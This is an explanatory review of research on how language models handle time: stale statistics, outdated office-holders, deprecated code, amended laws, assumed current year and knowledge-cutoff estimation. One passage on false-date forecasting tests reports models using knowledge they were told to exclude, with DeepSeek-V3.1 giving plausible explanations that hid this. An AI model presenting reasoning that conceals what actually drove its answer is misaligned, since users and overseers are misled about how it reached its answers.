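Models do much better with numbers that agencies publish and journalists repeat. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models knew some recent American economic statistics precisely, but did worse on older ones and mixed up first releases with later revisions. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact economic and financial values from before their knowledge cutoff. Good recall of the past doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's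 real-time inflation forecasts were mostly inaccurate and stale.

A model can learn last March's unemployment rate from repeated mentions, but the share of smokers among college-educated women in their thirties may never have appeared in a sentence. Plečko and colleagues' results partly fit this difference in how often figures are published. Models did best on arrests, census data, college degrees and occupations, and the exact tables for three of those four sources are online. A check for memorised questions found none, but a model could have learned the figures without seeing the questions.

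To avoid published numbers, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) computed 178 statistics for *OpenEstimate* from three datasets on health, job postings and company finance. Most of the statistics describe randomly chosen subgroups. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a best guess and a range of likely values.

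The researchers then found that only about five random cases from the same subgroup would do equally well. If 30% of a group has some condition, the share in a random sample of five people will typically be off by about 20 percentage points.

The results varied a lot by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than a sample of five for 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of those on job postings. Against a sample of 30, those shares fell to 38% and 9%. For company finance, the model was closer about half the time whatever the sample size, perhaps because a few huge companies can make even an average of 30 unreliable.

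Even so, combining o4-mini's estimate with a sample usually gave a better result than the sample alone. The same model did worse than the population average on Plečko and colleagues' benchmark, so its usefulness depends on what other information is available. Asking it helps someone who has no data, but usually adds little to a decent survey. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

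### Whether models follow opinion as it changes

All of these tests compare a model with the world at a single point in time. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know how a population has changed. It uses two long-running international surveys in which people in 72 countries answered the same questions between 1985 and 2022. In France, for example, the share of people who agreed that we worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020.

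The benchmark contains 10,360 pairs, each with an older and a newer survey of the same country. The model gets the question, country and year, and must estimate what percentage of people chose each answer. The full set of percentages matters because the most common answer often stays the same while opinion changes. In Bangladesh, "very bad" was the most common view of army rule in both 1996 and 2018, but its share fell from 70% to 39%.

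Saha and colleagues compared two sets of percentages by measuring how far people would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to turn one set into the other, as a share of the scale's full length. If everyone moved one step on a five-point scale, the distance would be 0.25. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey. They called opinion stable if it changed by 0.03 or less, and called a change of 0.20 or more very strong.

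Before scoring each of the six models, they removed the quarter of question-and-country combinations that it knew least about, judging by its answers when the prompt gave no year. The results are therefore somewhat flattering. These are the figures for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was the most accurate of the six:

| Change in opinion | Both years accurate | Only the older | Only the newer | Neither |
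|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 80.3% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Moderate | 66.4% | 10.5% | 15.9% | 7.2% |
| Strong | 37.0% | 23.7% | 30.6% | 8.7% |
| Very strong | 19.5% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 14.4% |

The method itself causes part of the fall in the first column. If opinion has moved by more than 0.20, no single estimate can be within 0.10 of both surveys, so a model that gives the same estimate for both years must fail. GPT-5.4 got both years right in about a fifth of these cases, which shows that its estimates reflect some of the change. But where opinion had been stable or had moved only moderately, all six models would have done better by repeating the estimate they gave when no year was specified, because adding the year changed estimates that were already close enough.

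Where opinion had moved most, all six models matched the newer survey more often than the older one, which suggests that they were not simply reproducing old opinions. GPT-5.4 matched only the newer survey in 38.4% of cases and only the older one in 27.7%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was just 1.5 points.

In tests by Saha and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B also leaned slightly towards the newest survey when the prompt gave no year. On questions with two surveys, its answer was closest to the newest one 55% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. With three or more surveys, the figures were 36% and 31%. Across the models, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. This is weak evidence of staleness, because many questions have three or more surveys and a random choice would often land on an earlier one.

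The bigger problem is that the models greatly underestimate large shifts in opinion, though they usually get the direction right. For very strong changes, GPT-5.4 gave the same estimate for both years in 10% of cases. In the rest, it typically predicted about a quarter of the real change. The other models captured between 27% and 40%, but gave identical estimates more often. The models also predicted noticeable change in about a third of the cases where there had been almost none.

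The models were worst at tracking changes in opinion on politics and outside the West. On questions about democracy in one of the two surveys, they got both years right 71% of the time when opinion was stable and 17% of the time when it had shifted strongly. Across all subjects in that survey, they got both years right for strong shifts 35% of the time in Western countries and 16% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa, though they did equally well in both regions when opinion was stable.

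These surveys end in 2022, before any of the six models was released, so the training text could have included all the changes. ChronoCulture shows that models may miss much of a change that happened well before their cutoff, but it can't measure how much worse they do on changes after the cutoff.

### Errors that ageing does not explain

Models sometimes err in the opposite direction from the one that old data would cause. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models fill in a standard depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, for people described by race, gender, income and relationship status. Two of the models, Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, were recent at the time. Keough instructed the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were in each group, then compared the scores with those from a national health survey.

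The models' scores were too high for every group that Keough could check, by between 2.8 and 5.5 points. Men (excluding transgender people, who can't be identified in the survey) averaged 2.5 in the survey and about 6.6 in the simulation. Women averaged 3.4 and 7.4. The models therefore came close to the real difference between men and women, although both averages were about 4 points too high. They were less accurate about racial differences. Two of the four models shrank the gaps between white people and Black or Hispanic people, and the other two flattened or reversed them.

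The survey data ran from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since, so Keough repeated the comparison with data from 2021 to 2023. The average survey score had risen from about 3 to about 4, partly because people now answered on a computer instead of speaking to an interviewer. Using the newer data reduced the models' errors by about a point but eliminated none of them. A model that relied on old figures should have given scores that were too low rather than too high.

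One likely reason for the high scores is that people write about depression mostly when they have it, which would be reporting bias, though Keough didn't test this. Another is that the models were simulating patients. One version of the prompt looked like a clinic's intake form, and the simulated scores were lower than those of people starting treatment. But the scores were also too high when the prompt was a person's description of themselves.

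Post-training can add errors of its own, as Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) show in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They asked OLMo 3, a fully public model with 7 billion parameters, to write short stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompt didn't give the person's gender, so the model had to choose one. They then compared its choices with American labour statistics for 2025.

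In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model's characters were women more often than real workers are. The base model already showed this tendency, and each stage of post-training increased it. By the last stage, the odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times those in the base model, enough to turn a 50% chance into 76%. The examples used in the first stage don't explain the shift, because words for women were only 7.7% more common in them than words for men, and most mentions of these occupations referred to men.

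Old text is also an unlikely cause, since women used to hold a smaller share of jobs such as doctor and scientist. A model that writes stories mostly about female doctors could still give the right figure if asked what share of doctors are women, but Gadhia and colleagues didn't ask that question.

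## When an old claim outnumbers its replacement

When a fact changes, text stating the old version remains. Suppose a company had the same chief executive for eight years, and web pages named her about 1,000 times a year. Her successor started 18 months before a model's training data ends, and web pages named him at the same rate. The training data then contains about 8,000 mentions of her as chief executive and 1,500 of him. A model that matches these frequencies will name her about 84% of the time when someone asks who runs the company, although it has also learned his name.

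A date in the question can change which answer the model gives. Most pages about the company's chief executive in the successor's second year refer to the successor, so a question that mentions that year should make the model more likely to name him. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term parametric temporal conflict for cases where a model's parameters contain both facts but the model gives the old one by default. Such a model needs only a cue that favours the new fact, whereas a model that never learned the fact has to be given it.

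### Telling conflict from ignorance

The definition has two parts. Given a plain question q, the model finds the old answer more probable than the new one:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

When the question also contains a time cue c, the order reverses by a wide margin:

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The researchers counted any reversal, however small. They scored each name by its average log probability per token, so that long names weren't at a disadvantage.

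A model that barely knows either name might also switch between them by accident. The researchers added a knowledge-recovery filter, which keeps a question only if the new name scores at least −3 when the question includes the date. This threshold is fairly low, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 5% per token. A two-token name passes even if the model gives its first token a probability of only 0.5%, as long as it gives the second 50%, because √(0.005 × 0.5) = 0.05.

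The test material was 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024, taken from the public database Wikidata. For the change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, the plain question is "Who is the head of state of France?" and a dated one would be "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"

"New" means only the later of two consecutive office-holders. Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017, so both names in this example are now out of date. The results mix pairs like this with pairs where the later name is still correct.

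Hossain and colleagues tested four base models, because training a model to chat could obscure what it had stored:

| Model | Prefers older name | Passes filter | Conflict rate after filter | Conflicts that a date prefix resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 81% |

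Conflict accounts for only a small part of the preference for older names. Before filtering, 7.3% of all questions met the definition of conflict for Llama, which is about one in seven of the questions where it preferred the older name. For the smallest model, 2.4% of all questions met the definition, or about one in 22 of those where it preferred the older name. The overall preference for older names is also weak, since these two models preferred the older name on about half of the questions, and a model that knew nothing would do the same.

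The date also pushed some answers in the wrong direction. Llama preferred the later name on 46.0% of all questions without the date and on 50.5% with it. Since 7.3% switched to the later name, about 2.8% must have switched away from it. The same calculation for the smallest model gives 2.4% switching to the later name and 1.9% switching away. Many of that model's apparent conflicts may therefore reflect only sensitivity to wording. The evidence for real conflict is much stronger in the larger models.

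The last column of the table shows the results of a second way of giving the date, a short prefix such as "In 2013:" before the plain question. With this prefix, the models gave the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. A high figure was likely, since the researchers had selected these questions because adding a date changed the answer. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42% of cases.

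All of these figures come from comparing the probabilities that the models assign to two given names. When the models wrote freely, they named the later office-holder in at most 21% of conflicts, whatever the prompt. Often they named nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." The conflict rates therefore describe which name the models give the higher probability, and don't show how often a chatbot user would get an outdated answer.

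### Where the date changes the answer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to see what changes.

The researchers ran the model on the dated question and saved the last token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the plain question, replaced the last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run. At the most effective layer in each model, this switched the preferred name from old to new in 72% to 85% of conflicts. This patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers.

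This is good evidence that the new name was available to the model, because the patched run never received the date as text. The saved activations already contained the effect of the date, so the experiment shows at which depth that effect reaches the answer, but not where the model stores the two names.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a cruder change, in which they averaged the difference that a date makes to the activations and added this average when the models answered plain questions. This switched 29% to 62% of conflicts to the newer name, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. The advantage was large in the two Qwen models but only about five to seven percentage points in Mistral and Llama.

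If a system could recognise conflicts in advance, it could add a date only where one was needed. The researchers trained a simple classifier to do this from the activations and measured it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen conflict higher than a randomly chosen question without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The classifier got between 0.47 and 0.66, and at the main threshold it caught only 3% to 23% of the conflicts. An earlier version got 0.60 to 0.69, but only because questions about the same country or company had appeared in both its training and test data.

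### Is repetition the cause?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that models give older facts instead of newer ones because the older facts appeared more often in training, as in the example of the chief executive. They did not test this directly, which would require counting how often each name occurs in the training text or retraining a model on different amounts of that text. They only compared models of different sizes and families.

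Some of their results fit the idea. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes of office in 2020 and 2021, which left successors little time to build up mentions. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts from 2022 to 2024.

Other results are harder to explain by repetition alone. Of 1,287 questions that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. The two Qwen models shared just 38 conflicts, although they have the same training data. Mistral and Llama shared 193, and the researchers suggest that this may reflect how recent their training data is. But Mistral and Llama had many more conflicts overall, and both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce given each model's total. Something about the facts or the text must make certain conflicts more likely, but it doesn't explain most of the variation.

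### Superseded functions in code

In software, researchers can compare old and new usage by counting, because a function and its replacement usually have different names. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and a library's maintainers often replace its functions. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, replaced torch.gels with torch.lstsq in 2019, then with torch.linalg.lstsq in 2021. A replaced function is called deprecated, meaning that it may still work for a while but new code should avoid it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses.

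Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that used a function from one of the pairs, cut each piece off just before the line containing that function, and had seven models write the next line. Most of the completions used neither the old function nor the new one. Among those that used one, 25% to 38% used the old function, depending on the model.

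This range depends heavily on the choice of test material, because 32% of the code samples originally used the old function. The models mostly continued in the style of the surrounding code, which served as a cue much like a date in a question. They chose the old function in 70% to 90% of the relevant completions when the sample came from old-style code, but in only 9% to 18% when it came from new-style code.

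Models can choose an old function even when its replacement is more common in public code. In the code that the researchers found, new functions outnumbered old ones by 19,103 to 9,022. The balance may have been different when developers collected the models' training data, so repetition could still be a cause. But models didn't consistently choose old functions more often in libraries where those functions were more common. In SciPy, a library for scientific computing, new uses outnumbered old ones by about six to one, and models still chose the old function roughly 30% to 50% of the time. In scikit-learn, the two were nearly equal in number, and models chose the old one less than 20% of the time.

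Models chose the old PyTorch functions about 50% to 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that the code around the old and new versions is similar. PyTorch moved many functions to a new location without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding lines give little hint of which version belongs there. Repetition probably matters most when, as here, the context doesn't favour the newer version.

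More recent work shows a model producing both versions from the same input. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes five completions of one piece of code. One used the deprecated torch.norm, one used its replacement, and three solved the problem in other ways. For another function, torch.svd, the model produced three completions, all using the deprecated version. The researchers then tried to make three small code models forget deprecated functions. This was considerably harder for functions that were deprecated after the models' training data ended, perhaps because the training text contained fewer examples of the replacement.

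Describing a change in the prompt doesn't always stop a model from using the old version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 library updates released after December 2023, chosen to be too recent for the models to have learned, so the old version was in the weights and the new one was in the prompt. With only a short description of the update, about 75% of the models' code followed it at least in part, and 42.55% of that code ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

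Models went back to the old function in only 16.4% of the failures to follow an update. In 42.1%, they left out the required function altogether. Many of the errors in code that did follow the update, such as wrong parameters, could happen with any unfamiliar function. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were old or small by current standards.

### Amended laws

In law, the right answer depends on when the events took place, so either the old or the new version of a rule can be correct. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German statutes, written with the help of a language model and checked by legal experts. In one, a tenant receives notice in February 2025 and objects by email. The objection is valid because the law has accepted objections in text form since 1 January 2025. Before then, the tenant would have needed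 to send a signed letter.

For 115 of the questions, the relevant amendment came after the training data of the two models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Without access to outside sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of them and Claude on 24%. Guessing would score about 50% on the many questions with a yes-or-no answer. A model that applies the old rule would be expected to score lower, since the researchers chose amendments that change the result. The prompt told the models to say when they lacked the information to answer, which Claude did 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

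To a user, these errors look the same as those caused by a conflict, but here the new rule was missing from the weights. When Prior and colleagues supplied the provisions in force on the relevant date, both models reached the right outcome on 83% to 87% of the questions.

The other 197 questions concern events to which an older version of the law applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 made it lawful. Three newer models, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, answered without outside sources. On the 113 questions that depended on a single provision, they reached the right outcome 35% to 50% of the time and applied the correct version of the law in 12% to 35% of their answers.

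All of these questions gave the date of the events, so including a date does not reliably get a model to apply the version of a rule in force at the time. Unlike with the dated questions about office-holders, the model had to work out that the date mattered. Some of the errors may come from applying the newer rule, which would be the opposite of the pattern with office-holders. But a model may also never have learned the details of either version, and Prior and colleagues call their evidence for a bias towards recent law mixed.

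### Are changeable facts easier to update?

A model that has stored several answers to a question may be less confident in any one of them. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing mutable facts, such as who a footballer plays for, with fixed facts, such as where someone was born. Models were less confident about the mutable ones. Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.28 for mutable facts and 0.55 for fixed facts with a single answer. Simple classifiers could also tell the two kinds apart from a model's activations, mostly with around 85% accuracy, so the models had learned something about which facts change.

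The researchers then gave each model a false update to a fact it had learned well, starting with "Imagine that", and asked it to complete a sentence about the fact. Five of the six models accepted updates to mutable facts more often than updates to fixed, single-answer ones. Llama-2 accepted 73% of the mutable updates and 57% of the fixed ones. The difference also appeared among the most famous people and places, so frequency alone doesn't explain it.

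Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *DYNAMICQA*. They gave models Wikipedia passages with the correct answer replaced by a similar but wrong one. Llama-2 adopted the replacement for 78% of fixed facts but only 61% of changeable ones. In their view, competing answers in the weights make a model less likely to adopt the answer in a passage.

Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, looked for the source of the disagreement by repeating both studies and then applying each one's method to the other's facts. The outcome depended mostly on which facts were used. Mutable facts from Fierro and colleagues' study were easier to update under either method. In Marjanović and colleagues' set, the supposedly mutable facts were harder to update in three of four models, even under Fierro and colleagues' method.

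The second set of facts deserves less weight. Marjanović and colleagues counted a fact as changeable if Wikidata users had edited it more than once, but an edit can also be a correction. More than half of these facts had only two edits, and some concern things that don't change, such as who directed a film.

The evidence for the first view is limited too. When Dey and colleagues ran the "Imagine that" test on three sizes of Gemma 3, a more recent model, mutable facts were clearly easier to update only in the middle size. In the smallest and largest, the rates were almost equal, and they consider the question open. The test also requires a model to answer from an invented fact, which is easier than choosing between two real ones. A model that will name any president it is told to imagine may still name the previous one when nothing in the prompt points to the current one.

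## What year a model assumes and how its data can be dated

Unless the prompt includes today's date, as it does in many products, a language model's only evidence of the current year is its training text. Researchers can find out which year a model treats as the present by asking it, or by checking which verb tense it uses with different years. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University compared the two approaches in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026). They found that a model learns the year it states and the year its verb tenses imply at different stages of training, and that changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

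### Reading the year from verb tense

If a model receives the words "In 1960 there", the most likely next word is "was". This shows only that the model's present is later than 1960. To find out how much later, the researchers repeated the prompt with every year from 1950 to 2050. For each year, they added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" and compared the total with that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year y for which

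P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Suppose a model assigns 52% probability to past-tense forms and 43% to present and future forms after "In 2022 there", but 38% and 56% after "In 2023 there" (all invented figures). Its associative current year is 2023, when the present and future forms become more likely than the past forms. Present and future count together because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

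The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them unfinished sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

Verb tense reveals the age of the training data because writers use the present tense for their own year and the past tense for earlier ones. Almost every web page that mentions 1960 was written long afterwards, so it describes that year in the past tense. Hardly any text in the corpus was written late enough to describe the corpus's last year that way.

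Across 13 base models, the associative current year, estimated from tense, differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years (about 10 months). An older method, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, was off by an average of 2.71 years (about 33 months) on the same models. Nearly all of the difference between the methods comes from newer models. For the five models whose data ends in 2020, the average error was 4.8 months using tense and six months using Wikipedia. For the eight whose data ends in 2023, the average errors were about 13 months using tense and 49 months using Wikipedia.

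This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which estimates the version of Wikipedia that a model knows best. That version can be years older than the newest text in the corpus, so part of the 2.71 years may reflect that gap rather than a mistake. The test of the tense method was also limited, because all 13 models have data ending in either 2020 or 2023. Eight of its 13 estimates were too early and one was too late. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to about nine months, but made the estimate for OLMo-2 7B five years too late.

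### Where the two years come from

OLMo-2's developers pretrained it first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the tense test after each stage. They also applied the same definition to samples of the training text by counting how often each tense followed the exact phrase "In [year] there" and how often each tense occurred in the same sentence as "in [year]".

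| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models assumed a later year when their training text was more recent, which is good evidence that they learn the year from corpus frequencies. The assumed year then stayed about the same through post-training.

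The year a model states depends on its post-training. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo-2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, both models answered every prompt with 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered data to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the years in them. The model consistently gave 2021 when they left out every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, and it gave 2223 when they added 200 to all the years in the examples. Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model to settle on one answer, and the years in the examples largely determine which one.

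The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. For the associative year, the researchers used a refined version of activation patching, the method that Hossain and colleagues used on office-holders. They found a single direction in the activations of OLMo-2 7B that carries the information about whether a year is past, at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with a different year changed the tense to match that year. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where the tense should have stayed the same anyway. This resembles how models recall facts, with the year in place of a person or country and the tense in place of the fact.

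No such pattern appeared for the declarative year. The researchers switched off parts of the network, a few layers at a time, while the model completed prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording, and the first token was often the most important even when it had nothing to do with time. This evidence is weaker than the result for tense, because the method may have been too crude to detect a shared process.

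### Telling a model what year it is

One remedy is to put the year in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user's first message. The researchers tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250 on a version of OLMo-2 1B that they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt. The model then gave the requested year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt set the year to 1988, for example, the model gave the year as 1988 but still treated every year up to 2021 as past.

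Larger and newer models did better in some cases, but there was no clear pattern by size. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated the right year every time. The 27B model used verb tenses that matched that year 53.3% of the time, the best result for tense, while the 9B model did so only 1.1% of the time. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by tense, but an edit aimed at one left the other nearly unchanged.

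The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for ordinary products, since few people need a model to act as if it were 1900 or 2250. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, a more realistic change, the fine-tuned model's tense switched at 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, it switched at 2024. A model might therefore state the correct date and still write about last year as if it were in the future, though the study didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary answers.

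### Questions that leave out the year

When a user asks GPT-4.1 "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and requests a single word, it answers yes with a probability close to 100%. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one. Obama left office in January 2017, and *Beyond Passing Tests* lists a stated June 2024 cutoff for GPT-4.1, so the training data should have covered several later Decembers.

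The model also answers that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on 7 December. When a question gives no year, the model seems to pick a time that fits the subject and make little use of the present, since it evidently doesn't place the present in the Obama years or the Ice Age. When asked whether Nazis ruled Germany, it gives "yes" a probability of almost 100% for 7 December but only about 20% for 12 December, perhaps because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941.

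These tests are informal, and the one-word limit makes them harder because it leaves no room to state the assumed year. "In December" can also mean any December, which is how Gemini interpreted the mammoth question in its written reasoning. Still, a user who asks what share of new cars "in June" were electric could get a figure for a June several years ago, even from a model that can correctly state the current year.

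Questions about the latest event in a series also give inconsistent evidence of the year a model assumes. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo-2 models about 18 recurring events and offices, such as the most recent Winter Olympics. An answer of "PyeongChang" would imply that the year is between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. Their verb tense implied that the year was 2023 or 2024, so a model's grammar can imply a much later year than its factual answers do. This fits the earlier finding that models can name an old office-holder because nothing in the question points to the new one.

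### Giving a model a false date

A date in a prompt can also bring in knowledge that the user wanted to exclude. Economists often test forecasting models on past periods. When they test a language model, they may tell it to pretend that a past date is today and to ignore everything that happened later. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia checked whether models follow such an instruction.

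One prompt gives the model a current date of 15 May 2005, along with the American central bank's interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt has the same figures and restriction but changes the date to February 2030. A model that follows the restriction has no information specific to either date beyond the figures, so its forecasts should be about the same.

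The researchers did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the false one. They asked for forecasts of growth and inflation as well as the interest rate. All three models they tested (Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) gave significantly different forecasts of all three quantities when given the false date. The gaps were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

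The figures for November 2008 were 0.8% growth, 3.7% inflation and a 1% interest rate. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts. With the date changed to 2030, they treated inflation as the bigger danger. Kimi K2 often mentioned events from after the permitted period. DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't always do so, and its explanations looked like sound economics. Only the comparison with 2030 suggested that it was using something other than the reasoning it gave.

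The models also failed when the ban began on the forecast date itself. In one forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 cited the fall in oil prices that came at the end of that year. This kind of failure can happen because the model knows what happened next, or because it knows much more about 2008 than about 2030. Either would make its forecasts look better on past data than on the real future.

The number 2030 itself might also affect a model's forecasts. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the forecast date through the years up to 2035, with a ban that began close to the models' release. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and false dates. The exceptions, including Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the time of year, were too small to explain most of the results.

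The tests show that a date gives only limited control over a model. A date from the training period leads the model to use what it learned about that time, which is why adding a date helped models name the right office-holder. But the date doesn't remove what the model learned about later years.

### Dating a model from outside

Users often need to know how old a model's information is, and a vendor's stated cutoff may be missing or misleading. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a question put to Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers whose blood lead level was at the limit the European Union had set in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model's answer relied on older American standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

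In 2024, Cheng and colleagues introduced a method that uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Text that a model has seen often in training usually has low perplexity.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates the date of a model's Wikipedia data using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The estimate is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity, measured on the opening of each page. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, this was around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. As few as 100 pages gave much the same result. The method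 requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

Pęzik and colleagues' method for dating a model's data needs only the model's answers to questions. They had DeepSeek-V3 write about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions that a model could answer without training on the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, from 0 for a wrong answer to 2 for a complete one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500.

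An algorithm called PELT searches the scores, in date order, for places where the average changes abruptly. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the average of their segment, plus a penalty for each break. In an invented example, eight scores run 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the penalty is 3. With a single average of 1, the squared differences add up to 8. A break in the middle reduces them to 0, so the total falls from 8 to 3 and PELT adds the break. Another break would add 3 without improving the fit. The number of breaks therefore comes from the data, and a model can have several.

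The results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, were:

| Model | Vendor's cutoff | Model's own answer | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
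| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None given | July 2024 | July 2024 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is the easiest method and the least reliable. Of the 34 models in which the algorithm found a break, 20 gave a cutoff earlier than their last break. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, answered September 2021, and a fifth gave it as one of two answers. This was the stated cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a lot of text on the web repeats it. The other models may have learned the date from that text, although Pęzik and colleagues didn't test this and suggest that overly cautious post-training could also be responsible.

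Questions about the news also have weaknesses. A model can guess the winner of a tennis match correctly half the time. If asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might say he is still alive, and the grader might accept this as reasonable. Such errors are scattered and shouldn't move a break much. A more serious problem is that small models know so little that a break may be hard to find. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored close to zero throughout and had no break.

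The result also depends on the subject tested. On the financial facts that Qian and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing from mid-2021 onward, more than two years before its last break on general news. Both results may be correct, because far more is written about a widely reported event than about a company's quarterly figures.

### Why one model has several cutoffs

Much of the difference between stated and effective cutoffs comes from old copies of text. Developers take most of their text from web archives such as Common Crawl, and an archive made in 2023 contains many older pages. RedPajama, a public training collection, includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. But when Cheng and colleagues searched the whole collection for Wikipedia text, more than 80% of what they found matched versions from before 2023. The model trained on RedPajama had its lowest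 perplexity on pages from mid-2019.

Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss pages that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020 because other sites had copied Wikipedia's pages.

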